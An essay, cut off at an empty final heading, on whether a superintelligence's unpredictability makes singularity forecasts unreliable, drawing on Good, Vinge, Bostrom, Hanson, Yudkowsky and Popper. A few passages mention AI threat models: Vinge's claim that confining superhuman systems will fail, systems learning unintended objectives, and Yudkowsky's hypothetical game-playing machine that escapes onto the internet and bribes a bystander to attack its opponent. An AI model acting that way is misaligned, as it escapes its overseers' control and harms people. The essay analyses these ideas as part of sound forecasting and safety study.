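# Does the unpredictability of a superintelligence make singularity forecasts unreliable?

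## What singularity forecasts claim and why unpredictability is held against them

A singularity forecast extends a trend or a growth model to predict that technological progress will become explosive, meaning that the rate of progress will keep rising, so that changes which once took centuries take years, and then less. In most versions the cause is superintelligence, a system that far surpasses the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Since AI research is intellectual work, a superintelligence could do it. This might start a feedback loop, usually called an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one.

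Singularity forecasts extrapolate from past trends. A forecaster measures some quantity over past years, such as the amount of computation that a fixed sum of money buys, fits a curve to the measurements, and extends it to a later date. This works as long as whatever produced the curve stays in place. Some critics argue that a superintelligence would break this condition, because humans have produced the curve so far, while most later progress would come from a system whose inventions nobody can foresee. Others say that the result depends on some small factor hidden in details that nobody knows. The strength of these criticisms depends on what a forecast claims, and people have used "singularity" for several different claims since the 1950s.

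### From von Neumann to Vinge

The use of "singularity" to describe technological progress goes back to *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), a memorial article for the mathematician by his friend. Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology kept advancing faster and seemed to be heading for an "essential singularity", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly, as 1/x does at zero. Ulam gave the idea one sentence in nearly fifty pages, with no date and no mention of intelligent machines.

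In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

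The last step in Good's argument requires more than each machine being able to design a better one. It also depends on how much better each successor is and how long it takes to arrive. If the first machine designs a successor 10 percent better than itself, that successor designs one 5 percent better, and the gain keeps halving, the machines can go on improving forever without any of them being more than about 21 percent better than the first. Good guessed that if people could build a machine of ordinary human ability, then at double the cost it could probably exhibit ultraintelligence. That is a guess about how much intelligence extra effort adds, and much of the later dispute is about the same question.

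Good wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Right after predicting an intelligence explosion, he called the resulting change in society unimaginable.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, made that admission central. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) lists four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depend largely on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Mostly because of that trend, Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. At the end of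 2026, the 2030 limit has not yet passed.

Vinge called the event a singularity because, once it happens, "our models must be discarded" and different rules apply. He thought writers of "hard" science fiction had felt this first. They tried to work out in specific stories what technology might do, and had begun to sense "an opaque wall across the future". The more carefully they extrapolated, the sooner they ran into something unknowable. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) explained that the mathematical analogy refers to the loss of some regularity and doesn't require anything to become infinite.

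### Three claims under one word

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to start a focused debate about Vinge's singularity concept. Hanson writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. From 6 to 20 September, anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change.

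One of the thirteen was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who complained that Vinge's word combined at least three separate claims. The first, which Bostrom called Verticality, is that technological change will become so fast that its curve looks nearly vertical. The second, Superintelligence, is that minds far beyond the human level will exist. The third, Unpredictability, is that we cannot know what the world will be like afterwards. Bostrom asked whether, if the first two claims turned out true and the third false, there would have been no singularity or one whose nature Vinge had mistaken.

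Bostrom regarded the definition of "singularity" as a question about words, but he thought it unfortunate that some people had made Unpredictability part of it. Unpredictability is a very strong claim, because it means that knowledge of the world after the transition is impossible, not just that we have little of it now. Anyone who really believed this would have no reason to try to steer the transition, since they could not anticipate the effects of any present action.

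Either of the other two claims, that superintelligence will arrive and that progress will become very fast, could also be true without the other. Max More, another of the commentators, could easily imagine superintelligence but predicted a "surge" whose effects would spread slowly, because even a superintelligence would need money, organisations and people's cooperation. Bostrom thought that mature nanotechnology, machinery that assembles products molecule by molecule, would make progress very fast by today's standards even without superintelligence.

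Anyone assessing a forecast most needs to know whether Unpredictability is part of what "singularity" means or a separate claim. If it is part of the meaning, every singularity forecast undermines itself by definition, whatever the data show. A separate claim would need its own argument, and a forecaster could predict superintelligence and explosive progress without accepting it.

The word still has several meanings. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) collected nine from the literature and credited Bostrom with identifying the three main groups. Some of the nine conflict. A few writers use the word for the point on an S-shaped curve where growth begins to slow. Others use it for the rate of progress becoming infinite in finite time, which Sandberg thought few people, if any, found plausible. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the singularity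 was already happening and described it as one continuous exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. His description fits accelerating change but doesn't include a point beyond which the future is unpredictable.

### Two objections

*Event Horizon Thesis*, by steven0461 on the wiki of the web forum LessWrong, makes the case for Unpredictability roughly as follows. If you could always predict what a superintelligence would do, you would be a superintelligence yourself. Since you are not one, you cannot always predict what it would do.

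To turn this against forecasts it helps to separate outputs from outcomes. An output is a particular action, design or proof. An outcome is the result it leads to, such as winning a game. The unknown-output objection then runs:

1. A singularity forecast extends a trend past the date at which superintelligence arrives.
2. After that date, the course of the trend depends on the superintelligence's outputs.
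3. Nobody of merely human intelligence can know what those outputs will be.
4. A forecast that depends on things nobody can know is unreliable.
5. So a singularity forecast is unreliable for everything after the arrival.

Premise 3 is the LessWrong argument, and it is quite plausible for outputs. Premise 2 needs closer scrutiny. A growth curve records outcomes, such as how much computation a dollar buys or how much an economy produces in a year. The trend depends on outputs in the sense that there would be no progress without inventions. That doesn't settle whether a forecaster has to know *which* inventions will be made, and steven0461 concedes that the argument does not rule out all predictions.

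The other objection has an older pedigree. The nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote about what he called singular points, and Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* reproduces some of his examples: a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside, a spark that kindles a forest, a spore that blights all the potatoes. On a watershed between two valleys, Maxwell observed, a deviation too small to perceive settles which valley we go down into, and prediction becomes impossible. There is a trace of the same thought in Vinge, who imagined the researchers themselves caught off guard, protesting that they had only been tweaking some parameters. As a criticism of forecasts, the small-factor objection runs:

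1. A singularity forecast says that progress will become explosive, when it might instead stay steady or level off.
2. Which of these happens depends on whether some quantity lies above or below a threshold.
3. Close to the threshold, a very small factor is enough to decide the matter.
4. Such factors lie in technical details that nobody yet knows.
5. So nobody can say whether progress will become explosive.

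Frost can tip Maxwell's rock because the rock was already balanced, but it would not move a rock at the bottom of a valley. So a critic who relies on premise 3 needs some evidence that AI progress is close to the dividing line, not just an appeal to unknown details. Without that evidence, the critic can try to name a factor that is small now and explain how it would become large. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford did roughly this at the 1998 symposium when he wrote that a simple "resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular.

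These objections give no support to the conclusion that progress will stay ordinary. A critic who cannot foresee a superintelligence's inventions also cannot foresee that they will be disappointing, and a hidden factor could make an intelligence explosion more likely as easily as less likely. If the objections are sound, they count against confidence in ordinary progress as well as confidence in a singularity.

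### The puzzle in Vinge's position

Vinge's own position looks awkward in this light, because he dates the singularity by extending a trend to the point where he says trends stop being a guide. This raises the question of why extrapolation should be trusted up to the singularity if it fails so badly right after it.

Vinge uses the hardware curve, which human engineers produced, only for the period in which human engineers are still doing the work. This resolves part of the puzzle, because he can consistently estimate when the singularity will happen while declining to describe what follows it.

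But Vinge does describe some of what lies behind the wall. He says that progress will be much faster once greater-than-human intelligence drives it, and he sees no reason why that progress should not include creating still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale. He argues that attempts to confine such entities will fail, and he says human extinction is possible. He bases all this mostly on analogies, above all with the rise of humans among the animals, so he is not extrapolating the hardware curve too far. Still, these are predictions about what lies behind the wall, and he could not make them if it were really opaque. Good is in the same position, because he called the explosion unquestionable even though he thought its effects were unimaginable.

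Vinge later made a milder claim. In a message that Hanson forwarded to the list during the 1998 discussion, Vinge (1998, *Singularity*) argued that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that the progress it brings would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. In his 2005 talk, he used "less knowable" instead. He admitted in his replies to the commentators that his intuition still favoured the strong version, but that he had no decisive argument for it. The milder version removes the inconsistency. It also supports the critics less, because "less understandable" is a matter of degree, while premise 3 of the unknown-output objection is that nobody can know.

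### Forecasts of arrival, of speed and of the world afterwards

A published singularity forecast often combines two or three separate forecasts. Ray Kurzweil, probably the best-known forecaster in this field, predicts human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. The first date is a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive, and the sixteen-year gap is a forecast of how quickly the singularity will follow. The objections apply very differently to these two forecasts.

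In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) made the case that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. He compared estimates of the brain's processing power with the trend in computer hardware, and considered how people might create the software. His forecast doesn't depend on what a superintelligence would output, so the objection that this output is unknown hardly weakens it.

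An arrival forecast can also tolerate surprisingly large errors. Vinge reports that participants at a 1992 workshop disagreed about how far computers still had to go. One minority thought the largest machines were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case the shortfall might be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a thousandfold increase takes about 15 years and a ten-billionfold increase about 50. So a disagreement by a factor of ten million moves the date by 35 years. That is a lot for anyone making plans, but small errors would change the date only slightly. The forecast would fail if the trend ended, and Vinge took that possibility seriously. He thought that if the larger shortfall was the true one, hardware might level off in the early 2000s because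 people could not automate the design work, and the singularity might never come.

Vinge distinguishes a soft takeoff, in which the transition takes years and people may argue about when it began, from a hard takeoff, which might be over in less than 100 hours with no obvious warning. Ten years is almost nine hundred times as long as 100 hours, so forecasters who agree about when the transition will arrive can still differ enormously about how fast it will go. The small-factor objection is strongest against these forecasts of speed. In the line of machines whose gains halve each time, total improvement levels off at 21 percent. If the gain instead stays at 10 percent, the latest machine after 25 rounds is more than ten times as good as the first, and the machines are still improving. Both lines start with the same 10 percent step, so an observer who saw only that step could not tell them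 apart. The unknown-output objection also applies, but less directly, because the speed depends on how productive the machines' work is overall and perhaps not on what any particular design looks like.

The unknown-output objection applies most strongly to forecasts of the world after superintelligence, especially detailed ones. Someone who names the technologies of the following decade is directly predicting a superintelligence's outputs.

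Forecasts of arrival and forecasts of speed are not fully separate. If machines well short of superintelligence do part of the research, the feedback loop starts before superintelligence arrives, and the arrival date depends on how strong the loop is. An assessor therefore has to check whether a forecast of arrival also relies on a forecast of speed.

### What to ask, and in what order

An assessor who starts with the data is likely to waste effort, because until it is clear which quantity the conclusion depends on, nobody can say which data are relevant. It makes more sense to ask:

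1. What exactly is unpredictable? If only the outputs are, and the forecast concerns outcomes, the unknown-output objection may miss it altogether.
2. Which number does the conclusion depend on, and at what value does explosive growth give way to something slower? A critic who suspects a hidden factor should be able to say where it would enter.
3. What do the data say about that number, and would a different curve or a different measure of progress fit the same past and give a different future?
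4. How did earlier forecasts of the same kind turn out?
5. What probability is left for explosive progress, once the assessor allows that the model itself may be wrong?

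## Telling unpredictable actions from predictable results

A weak chess player can easily predict that a strong opponent will win, even without being able to predict the opponent's moves. This makes chess a good test of the unknown-output objection, which is that nobody can forecast the results of a superintelligence's actions because nobody can foresee the actions themselves.

Suppose you are playing chess against someone much better than you. If you could predict what your opponent would do in every position, you could play just as well by making those moves yourself. Since you don't play that well, there must be many moves you cannot predict. Yet you can be nearly certain that you will lose. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this state of mind Vingean uncertainty, in which you cannot predict a smarter agent's actions but can still predict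 some of their results.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, presents much the same argument as steven0461's *Event Horizon Thesis* in the form of a proof by contradiction.

The proof only rules out predicting all of a superintelligence's decisions, or at least the hard ones. A chess beginner can predict that a grandmaster will take an undefended queen without playing as well as one. Yampolskiy says it is impossible to predict specific actions "precisely and consistently", but that statistical predictions can still do better than chance. He concludes that nobody will ever be able to make AI perfectly safe, not that forecasting is hopeless, and he spends much of the paper collecting things that people may be able to predict about intelligent systems.

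### What a chess rating predicts

Chess federations rate players with a system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Equal players each expect 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. With a lead of 800, the power of ten is 10^(−2), or 0.01, so the expected score is 1/1.01, which is about 0.99. Over a hundred games the stronger player should collect about 99 points, for instance from 98 wins and two draws.

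The formula's only input is the difference between two players' ratings, which come from the results of earlier games. It uses no information about openings, positions or style, so the figure of 0.99 doesn't help predict which of the twenty legal first moves White will play.

A wider gap in skill makes the result of a game easier to predict and the moves harder. In chess against an equal, you can guess many of your opponent's moves because you would have considered the same ones, but you have little idea who will win. An ordinary player facing Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would have guessed far fewer of the moves but could have been sure of losing. Even its programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew it would try to win because they had built it to search for winning positions.

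### Why the steps can be harder to predict than the result

Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way the friend will go at each intersection, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. He would make the same prediction if the friend lived in another part of the city, even though every turn might be different.

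In many forecasts, small errors grow at every step. A meteorologist, for example, computes tomorrow's weather from today's, and the next day's from tomorrow's. A driver, by contrast, corrects errors. If roadworks close one street, the driver takes another, and a passenger's forecast of the destination is still good. A thermostat also corrects errors, even though it isn't intelligent. If you set it to 20 degrees, you can predict next week's room temperature without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. In both cases, the actions vary with the circumstances, but the result stays the same because the driver or thermostat keeps adjusting its actions to reach it.

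Yudkowsky argues that uncertainty about every action doesn't have to make the result uncertain. He imagines a computer that plays chess by choosing each move at random, using the probabilities he would assign to Kasparov's moves in that position. At every turn, he has the same expectations about the computer's next move as he would about Kasparov's. But he would easily beat the computer and easily lose to Kasparov.

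Made-up numbers show how this can happen. Say that at each turn Yudkowsky assigns a total probability of 2 percent to moves that lose the game, because he can't rule out that they have some hidden point. The computer will play one of them about once in fifty turns. Its chance of avoiding them for a forty-move game is 0.98^40, or about 45 percent, so it loses more than half its games this way. Kasparov does not blunder at that rate. The 2 percent reflects how poorly Yudkowsky can tell a blunder from a brilliant sacrifice.

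A surprising move from the random computer is therefore probably a blunder, while one from Kasparov probably means he has seen something you missed. The more his move surprises you, the more reason you have to worry.

Premise 4 of the unknown-output objection was that a forecast is unreliable if it depends on things nobody can know. This is false as a general rule. An amateur playing Kasparov can reliably forecast that Kasparov will win, even though the win depends on moves the amateur can't know in advance. The critic needs to show that singularity forecasts lack whatever makes the chess forecast reliable.

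### When the result becomes unpredictable too

Yudkowsky can count on reaching the airport because he knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city. More generally, to predict a result without predicting the steps, you need to know the agent's goal, have reason to think the agent is competent, and know the rules of the domain well enough to tell what a competent agent can achieve.

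The biggest worry with a superintelligence is its goal. An 800-point lead doesn't help predict the winner if the stronger player is a teacher who wants the child across the board to win. The definition of superintelligence covers ability but not aims. In his comment for Hanson's 1998 discussion, Bostrom was fairly relaxed about this. He thought a superintelligence would have its makers' values unless they made a serious mistake, so a forecaster could list the values that influential people are likely to hold and expect the world to settle into whatever state best satisfies one of them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats that mistake as a central problem. Even when developers specify the right objective, the system may learn to pursue a different one.

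Some things can still be predicted without knowing the goal. Yudkowsky imagines finding a huge alien machine. We might have no idea what it was for, but from its metal pipes and superconducting cables we could tell that someone very capable had designed it to move energy efficiently. Energy is useful for almost any purpose, so agents with very different final goals have reason to collect it, an idea called instrumental convergence. Yampolskiy goes further and asserts that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same intermediate goals. Forecasting continued AI progress doesn't require a claim that strong. It is enough that the system, or the people directing it, want better AI.

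A superintelligence meets the competence condition by definition, but a forecaster still has to judge whether a particular system is competent, and surprising behavior doesn't establish that. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that an AI can be unpredictable while being less capable than we are, if it searches among options that people find hard to think about. He thinks most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description. An observer can predict neither the actions of such a system nor their results, which is a worse position than Vingean uncertainty.

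Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable for us when we can't hold all its options in our minds. This depends on the setting as much as on the agent. A novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows it won't knock the board over. Superior ability predicts victory only in games where better play can change the result. In noughts and crosses, even a perfect player only draws against someone who knows the basic strategy.

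The real world allows many possible actions, and people do not know all its rules. Yudkowsky imagines a machine playing noughts and crosses that uses its own transistors as a radio transmitter, gets onto the internet, and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. He uses the term *strong* uncontainability only for agents that rely on facts we don't have, so that we would not recognise a winning strategy even if we saw it. His example is someone in the eleventh century who wants a cool house. That person would understand a plan to run river water over the walls, but would not see from a drawing of an air conditioner why it should work.

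An eleventh-century householder who learned only that someone extremely capable had set out to cool the house could expect it to become at least as cool as river water would make it, since the capable person could use river water too. The householder could not predict how much cooler it might get or what side effects the cooling might have. So when an agent's goal is known, options an observer doesn't know about do little to weaken predictions of what the agent will at least achieve, but they do much more to weaken predictions of what it cannot achieve and of side effects.

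Some upper limits are more reliable than others. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that we understand chemistry well enough to say that even an arbitrarily smart agent could not turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive reagents. He also quotes the reply that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated the twentieth, and that we have no special reason to believe ours is the first generation to have found the true laws of the universe. I don't expect a general answer to this, but we don't need one, because how far to trust an upper limit depends on how well people have tested the rules behind it. They have tested chemistry far more thoroughly than any theory of how fast research can progress.

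### Is everything after a singularity unknowable?

Hanson quotes Vinge as saying that beyond the singularity "things are completely unknowable". Taken literally, this goes well beyond Vingean uncertainty, because it implies that results are unpredictable as well as actions. Even Bostrom's definition of Unpredictability, as reprinted in *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013), makes a possible exception for what follows directly from physics.

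The physicist Michael Nielsen concluded that "unknowable" must mean "unpredictable" here. To predict something, in his sense, is to give different possible futures different probabilities, so a prediction need not be certain. Before the American presidential election of 1996, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but there was good reason to think it very likely. By this standard, the future is unpredictable only to someone who has no reason to think any outcome more likely than any other. Nielsen thought it ridiculous to say that we would be in this position after machines had become dominant. Predictions might become much less reliable, but people could still rule some things out, such as signals that travel faster than light.

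This is enough to refute "completely unknowable", but it doesn't help a forecaster much. Nielsen conceded that such limits are arguably not very interesting, and he was unsure whether anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop.

Bostrom points out that total unpredictability would leave us no reason to try to influence the transition. This isn't evidence against total unpredictability, since we might really have no such reason, but anyone who believes in it has to accept that consequence. Vinge was not willing to. In his replies, he wrote that if the transition is gradual, speculating about superhumans is "a matter of life and death", which makes sense only if some speculations are better than others.

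Bostrom also distinguished predicting a mind's behavior from understanding its experiences. Like goldfish, we may be unable to imagine what a vastly superior mind would experience, but we could still predict much of what it would do. For example, he expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and competing agents to behave in some of the ways that economics predicts.

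Hanson disputed the goldfish comparison. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of abstract thought, not because we are a certain distance above them on a scale of intelligence. Humans have general language and can reason about minds unlike their own, so he thought they should be able to grasp the general nature of a much more capable mind. He granted that new kinds of mind might make the future somewhat harder to foresee, but he expected our view of it to fade into "a fog of possibilities, as usual" rather than stop at a sharp horizon.

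In *Re: The Singularity*, Hanson (1998) replied to a member of the Extropians list who thought it impossible to assign probabilities to a superintelligence's actions. Hanson argued that most human knowledge does not consist of equations derived from first principles. People who understand banking well, for example, know things that bear on banking after a singularity, even if nobody has written a textbook on it. He added that people in 1998 knew more about the year 2098 than people in 1898 did, and would probably know more again in ten years. Because insight grows in small steps like this, he saw no point in the future beyond which we know nothing.

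Hanson's case has a gap, because being able to understand something once it is explained doesn't mean being able to foresee it. People in the eleventh century had language and abstract thought, and a patient teacher could have taught them how an air conditioner works, but they could not have predicted it. A general mind may be able to anticipate an outcome, such as cooler houses, without being able to anticipate the machine that produces it.

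### What the goldfish analogy gets right

Vinge kept using the analogy for many years. In a 2008 interview published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), he said that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon.

The analogy is strongest as a reply to Nielsen. A goldfish has no concept of an interview, so it cannot assign any probability to one taking place. If the most important results of superintelligence are things for which we have no concepts, they will be missing from every list of possible futures we draw up. A careful forecaster can reserve some probability for "something not on this list", but can't say much about what that something would be.

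Simple creatures can anticipate some of what humans do. A butterfly flies away from an approaching person as it would from any large animal, which is reasonable because people sometimes try to catch butterflies. Its model of humans is extremely crude but works for the few things that matter to it. Growth forecasts are similarly crude. They cover quantities people already have concepts for, such as computation per dollar, and leave out nearly everything else about the future.

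Goldfish also had no part in making humans, whereas people will build the first superintelligence, or build the systems that build it. This may give people information about it that goldfish never had about humans. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky and Herreshoff as saying that even when we can't predict a smarter agent's exact actions, we may be able to predict the consequences of running it by inspecting its design. How much this helps depends on whether the builders can read the design. Deep Blue's programmers could see what it was searching for, but developers may not notice when a system has learned the wrong objective.

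Vinge suggested that the unknowability might not matter, because people might become smarter along the way. He told Orban that the roboticist Hans Moravec had raised this with him in 1982. Moravec expected to "ride that curve" and to find the transition quite clear as it happened. In a message to the 1998 discussion, Vinge had agreed that someone who became greater than human would see a horizon rather than a singularity, though he doubted whether it would still be the same person in any ordinary sense. This doesn't help with forecasting, because Moravec expected to understand each stage when he reached it, while a forecaster has to describe it beforehand.

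By the end of their 1998 exchange, Vinge and Hanson disagreed less than the slogans suggest. Vinge said he found Hanson's more level-headed view increasingly plausible. He described a superhuman whose conscious self was not much deeper than a human's, but whose enormous unconscious processing made it resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition. Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and thought the central issue was now timing. In his view, most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might create something hard for us to imagine within a billion years, but Vinge was suggesting that it would probably take a few decades to build superhuman AI and then only a few years for the world to change that much.

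### Arrival, aftermath and speed

Vingean uncertainty hardly affects forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive, as long as humans do most of the work until then. But it can begin earlier. As *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out, it appears whenever an AI system becomes better than people in its own domain, as Deep Blue did in chess. If such systems take over parts of AI research early, forecasters will be unable to predict some of the steps leading to superintelligence, and the uncertainty will grow gradually, more like Hanson's fog than Vinge's wall.

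Unpredictability most affects forecasts of what happens after the singularity, because predicting a superintelligence's specific inventions is like predicting Kasparov's next twenty moves. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the same reason to explain why it is so hard to write concrete stories about how a misaligned AI would cause a catastrophe. More abstract predictions are more reliable. We can expect a capable agent to gather energy, or to stay within well-tested physical laws, without knowing any of its designs.

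Forecasts of speed are harder to classify. A growth rate is a result, so a forecaster doesn't need to know the individual inventions behind it. Yudkowsky (2007) sorts ideas about the singularity into three schools. He describes the strong form of one, Accelerating Change, as holding that technology follows smooth and typically exponential curves, which make prediction possible. Vingean uncertainty neither refutes nor supports that claim. The chess forecast was easy partly because a game can end in only three ways, whereas the range of possible growth rates is much wider.

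If your chess opponent is rated 800 points above you, you will almost certainly lose, but you can't predict from the ratings whether the game will last twenty moves or sixty. Likewise, if a superintelligence is better than people at AI research, it should make at least the improvements that people would have made in its place. But we can't infer from this how quickly the improvements will follow one another, or whether each will be harder to find than the last, as Hanson suspected.

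You can estimate how long you will last against a chess grandmaster from the length of other people's games against grandmasters, without predicting any of the moves. The closest equivalent in AI research is the record of how much effort past improvements took. No record of research by superintelligences exists yet, so the forecaster has to assume that some relation between effort and progress seen in human research will continue to hold. Karl Popper and David Deutsch doubted that anyone can foresee the growth of knowledge even when humans produce it, so their doubt would apply to the forecast whether or not a superintelligence ever appeared.

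## Judging whether the pace of discovery can be forecast

The chess forecast worked partly because nothing a strong player does can change the rules of chess, but in research, some inventions change how quickly the next ones arrive. Suppose an AI system finds a training method that halves the time every later experiment takes. Progress after that could run up to twice as fast, and a forecaster could not have allowed for this without knowing that such a method existed. A critic can therefore accept that a growth rate is an outcome and still object that this outcome depends on the outputs. This makes the unknown-output objection considerably stronger, and it now resembles an argument that the philosopher Karl Popper used against forecasts of history in general.

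### Popper's argument from the growth of knowledge

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper attacked "historicism", his name for the view that social science can discover where history is bound to go. He had worked out most of the book by 1935, but thought it showed only that historicism was a poor method. In the 1957 preface he announced an actual refutation, which *Can we predict the future course of history?* outlines in three steps:

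1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
2. We cannot predict the future growth of our scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. So we cannot predict the future course of human history.

Few people, and especially few singularity forecasters, would dispute premise 1. The argument depends on premise 2, as Mises Wire notes. Popper defended that premise by arguing that we cannot know today what we will only find out tomorrow. Anyone who could derive tomorrow's discovery by scientific methods today would already have made it.

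The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated this in *After Virtue* (1981) with someone in the Stone Age who predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. When a listener asks what a wheel is, the forecaster has to describe a rim, spokes and an axle, and in doing so invents the wheel.

The wheel example is persuasive about predicting a specific invention, but a forecaster could have predicted an easier way to move heavy loads without any idea of an axle. Premise 2 is ambiguous because "growth of knowledge" can mean what people will learn, or how much they will learn and how fast. The wheel example supports only the first reading. To reach a conclusion about pace, the critic must also assume that pace depends so heavily on content that nobody can estimate the pace without knowing the content.

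Popper accepted some predictions about society, such as an economist's prediction of what will happen under stated conditions. He ruled out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge affects it. This rules out much of what singularity forecasters say, because new knowledge drives the whole process they describe. They can still put their claims in conditional form. Popper accepted the sort of claim that says "If research effort grows this fast and ideas get harder to find at that rate, progress will speed up." A forecast that the singularity will come in 2045 would qualify only if the forecaster could also defend the conditions behind the date.

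### Prediction and prophecy

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch, who draws heavily on Popper, distinguishes predictions, which are conclusions about the future that follow from good explanations, from prophecies, which are claims about what nobody can know yet. Anything that depends on knowledge people have still to create falls into the second group. Deutsch remarks that people in 1900 had not thought of nuclear power or the internet at all, so they gave them no probability, not even a low one.

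David Deutsch uses the Sun in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997) to show that future knowledge can affect even astrophysical forecasts. Astrophysicists can work out what the Sun should look like in several billion years, but by then our descendants might know how to alter it and have reasons to do so. The forecast therefore depends on the unstated condition that nobody with the relevant knowledge interferes.

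By Deutsch's standard, forecasting that you will lose to a grandmaster is a prediction, because we understand why better players win. Extending a curve to a singularity without explaining the curve's shape is prophecy, even if the singularity arrives on the forecast date. A forecaster who can explain the shape may be making a prediction, provided the explanation also applies to research by machines.

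Many everyday forecasts fall somewhere in between. A publisher can be fairly confident that a novelist who has written ten books will finish an eleventh, although even the novelist doesn't know the whole plot yet. The publisher relies on long experience of how often novelists finish their books, and has no theory of how they come up with plots.

### Unknown contents, steady rate

An insurer may know quite accurately how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. A singularity forecaster can similarly argue that discoveries come at a regular rate even though their contents are unpredictable. This is probably the best reply to Popper, because it accepts premise 2 in the sense he gave reasons for. Long records of technology trends contain several candidates for such a rate.

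The critic can answer that a regularity lasts only as long as its causes. The insurer's figure is good while people build and heat their houses the same way. If the city replaces its wooden houses with brick ones, the old figure no longer applies. Popper made a similar point about trends in a passage quoted by Farnam Street. However carefully you watch a single caterpillar develop, he argued, you will not learn that it will turn into a butterfly.

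This answer is awkward for singularity forecasters in particular, because they themselves predict that machines will take over the research.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-generated manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems in mathematics, including some in theoretical computer science. In *Open No More* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow judged that theoretical computer science had progressed more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades. The 24-hour figure is partly due to OpenAI releasing everything at once, since some of the manuscripts are dated 23 September. But even thirty years' progress in one year would be thirty times the old rate, and nobody could have predicted that from the number of problems people used to solve each year.

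The same release also gives some support to forecasting. The AI solved fewer than 10 percent of the problems OpenAI gave it. If OpenAI ran the same system on a second batch of similar problems, a forecaster could sensibly predict a success rate a little below 10 percent, even without knowing which problems it would solve. A new regularity can thus replace the old one. But a forecaster learns the new rate only after the new cause is at work, which is too late to predict the transition.

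In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow writes that he has "given up predicting what AI will prove next". He recalls a 2022 article in which he thought AI was still far from filling in the details of his informal proofs and checking them. Less than five years later, AI was finding the proofs itself. His mistake in 2022 was about how fast AI would progress, so he would not have avoided it by declining to predict what AI would prove.

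### Many small discoveries or a few decisive ones

The size of individual discoveries partly determines how steady progress is. If a field makes an average of 400 small discoveries a year, each independent of the others and each adding the same amount to progress, chance alone will make the yearly number vary by about the square root of 400, which is 20, or 5 percent. That variation is small enough for a forecaster to tolerate.

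If the same total progress came from four large discoveries in an average year, the typical variation would be two discoveries, or half the average. About one year in nine would bring seven or more, and about one in fifty-five would bring none. If each discovery also sped up the search for the next, a lucky year would bring later discoveries forward, and the forecast's error would grow.

In forecasting the pace of discovery, the independence of the discoveries matters as much as their number. Thousands of mathematicians with different ideas get stuck at different times, so their failures partly cancel out. The October manuscripts came from one company's AI. Improving such a system may make it better in dozens of fields at once, and any blind spot it has will be the same in all of them. Four hundred discoveries from a single system could therefore be almost as hard to forecast as one large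 discovery.

A shared belief can have a similar effect on people. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood says that people's belief in the conjecture probably limited their progress. The model used known tools, and Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, says it did not invent anything fundamentally new. People may therefore have missed the disproof because of where they looked, rather than because they lacked a new idea.

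If a machine makes discoveries by trying combinations of known tools, its rate of progress may be somewhat predictable, because it should depend largely on how much the machine searches, which computing power roughly measures. Forecasters have no comparable measure when a field needs a wholly new idea. A forecaster who relies on a steady rate should therefore be able to show that AI research advances mostly in small steps and by many separate routes.

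### Predicting from limits

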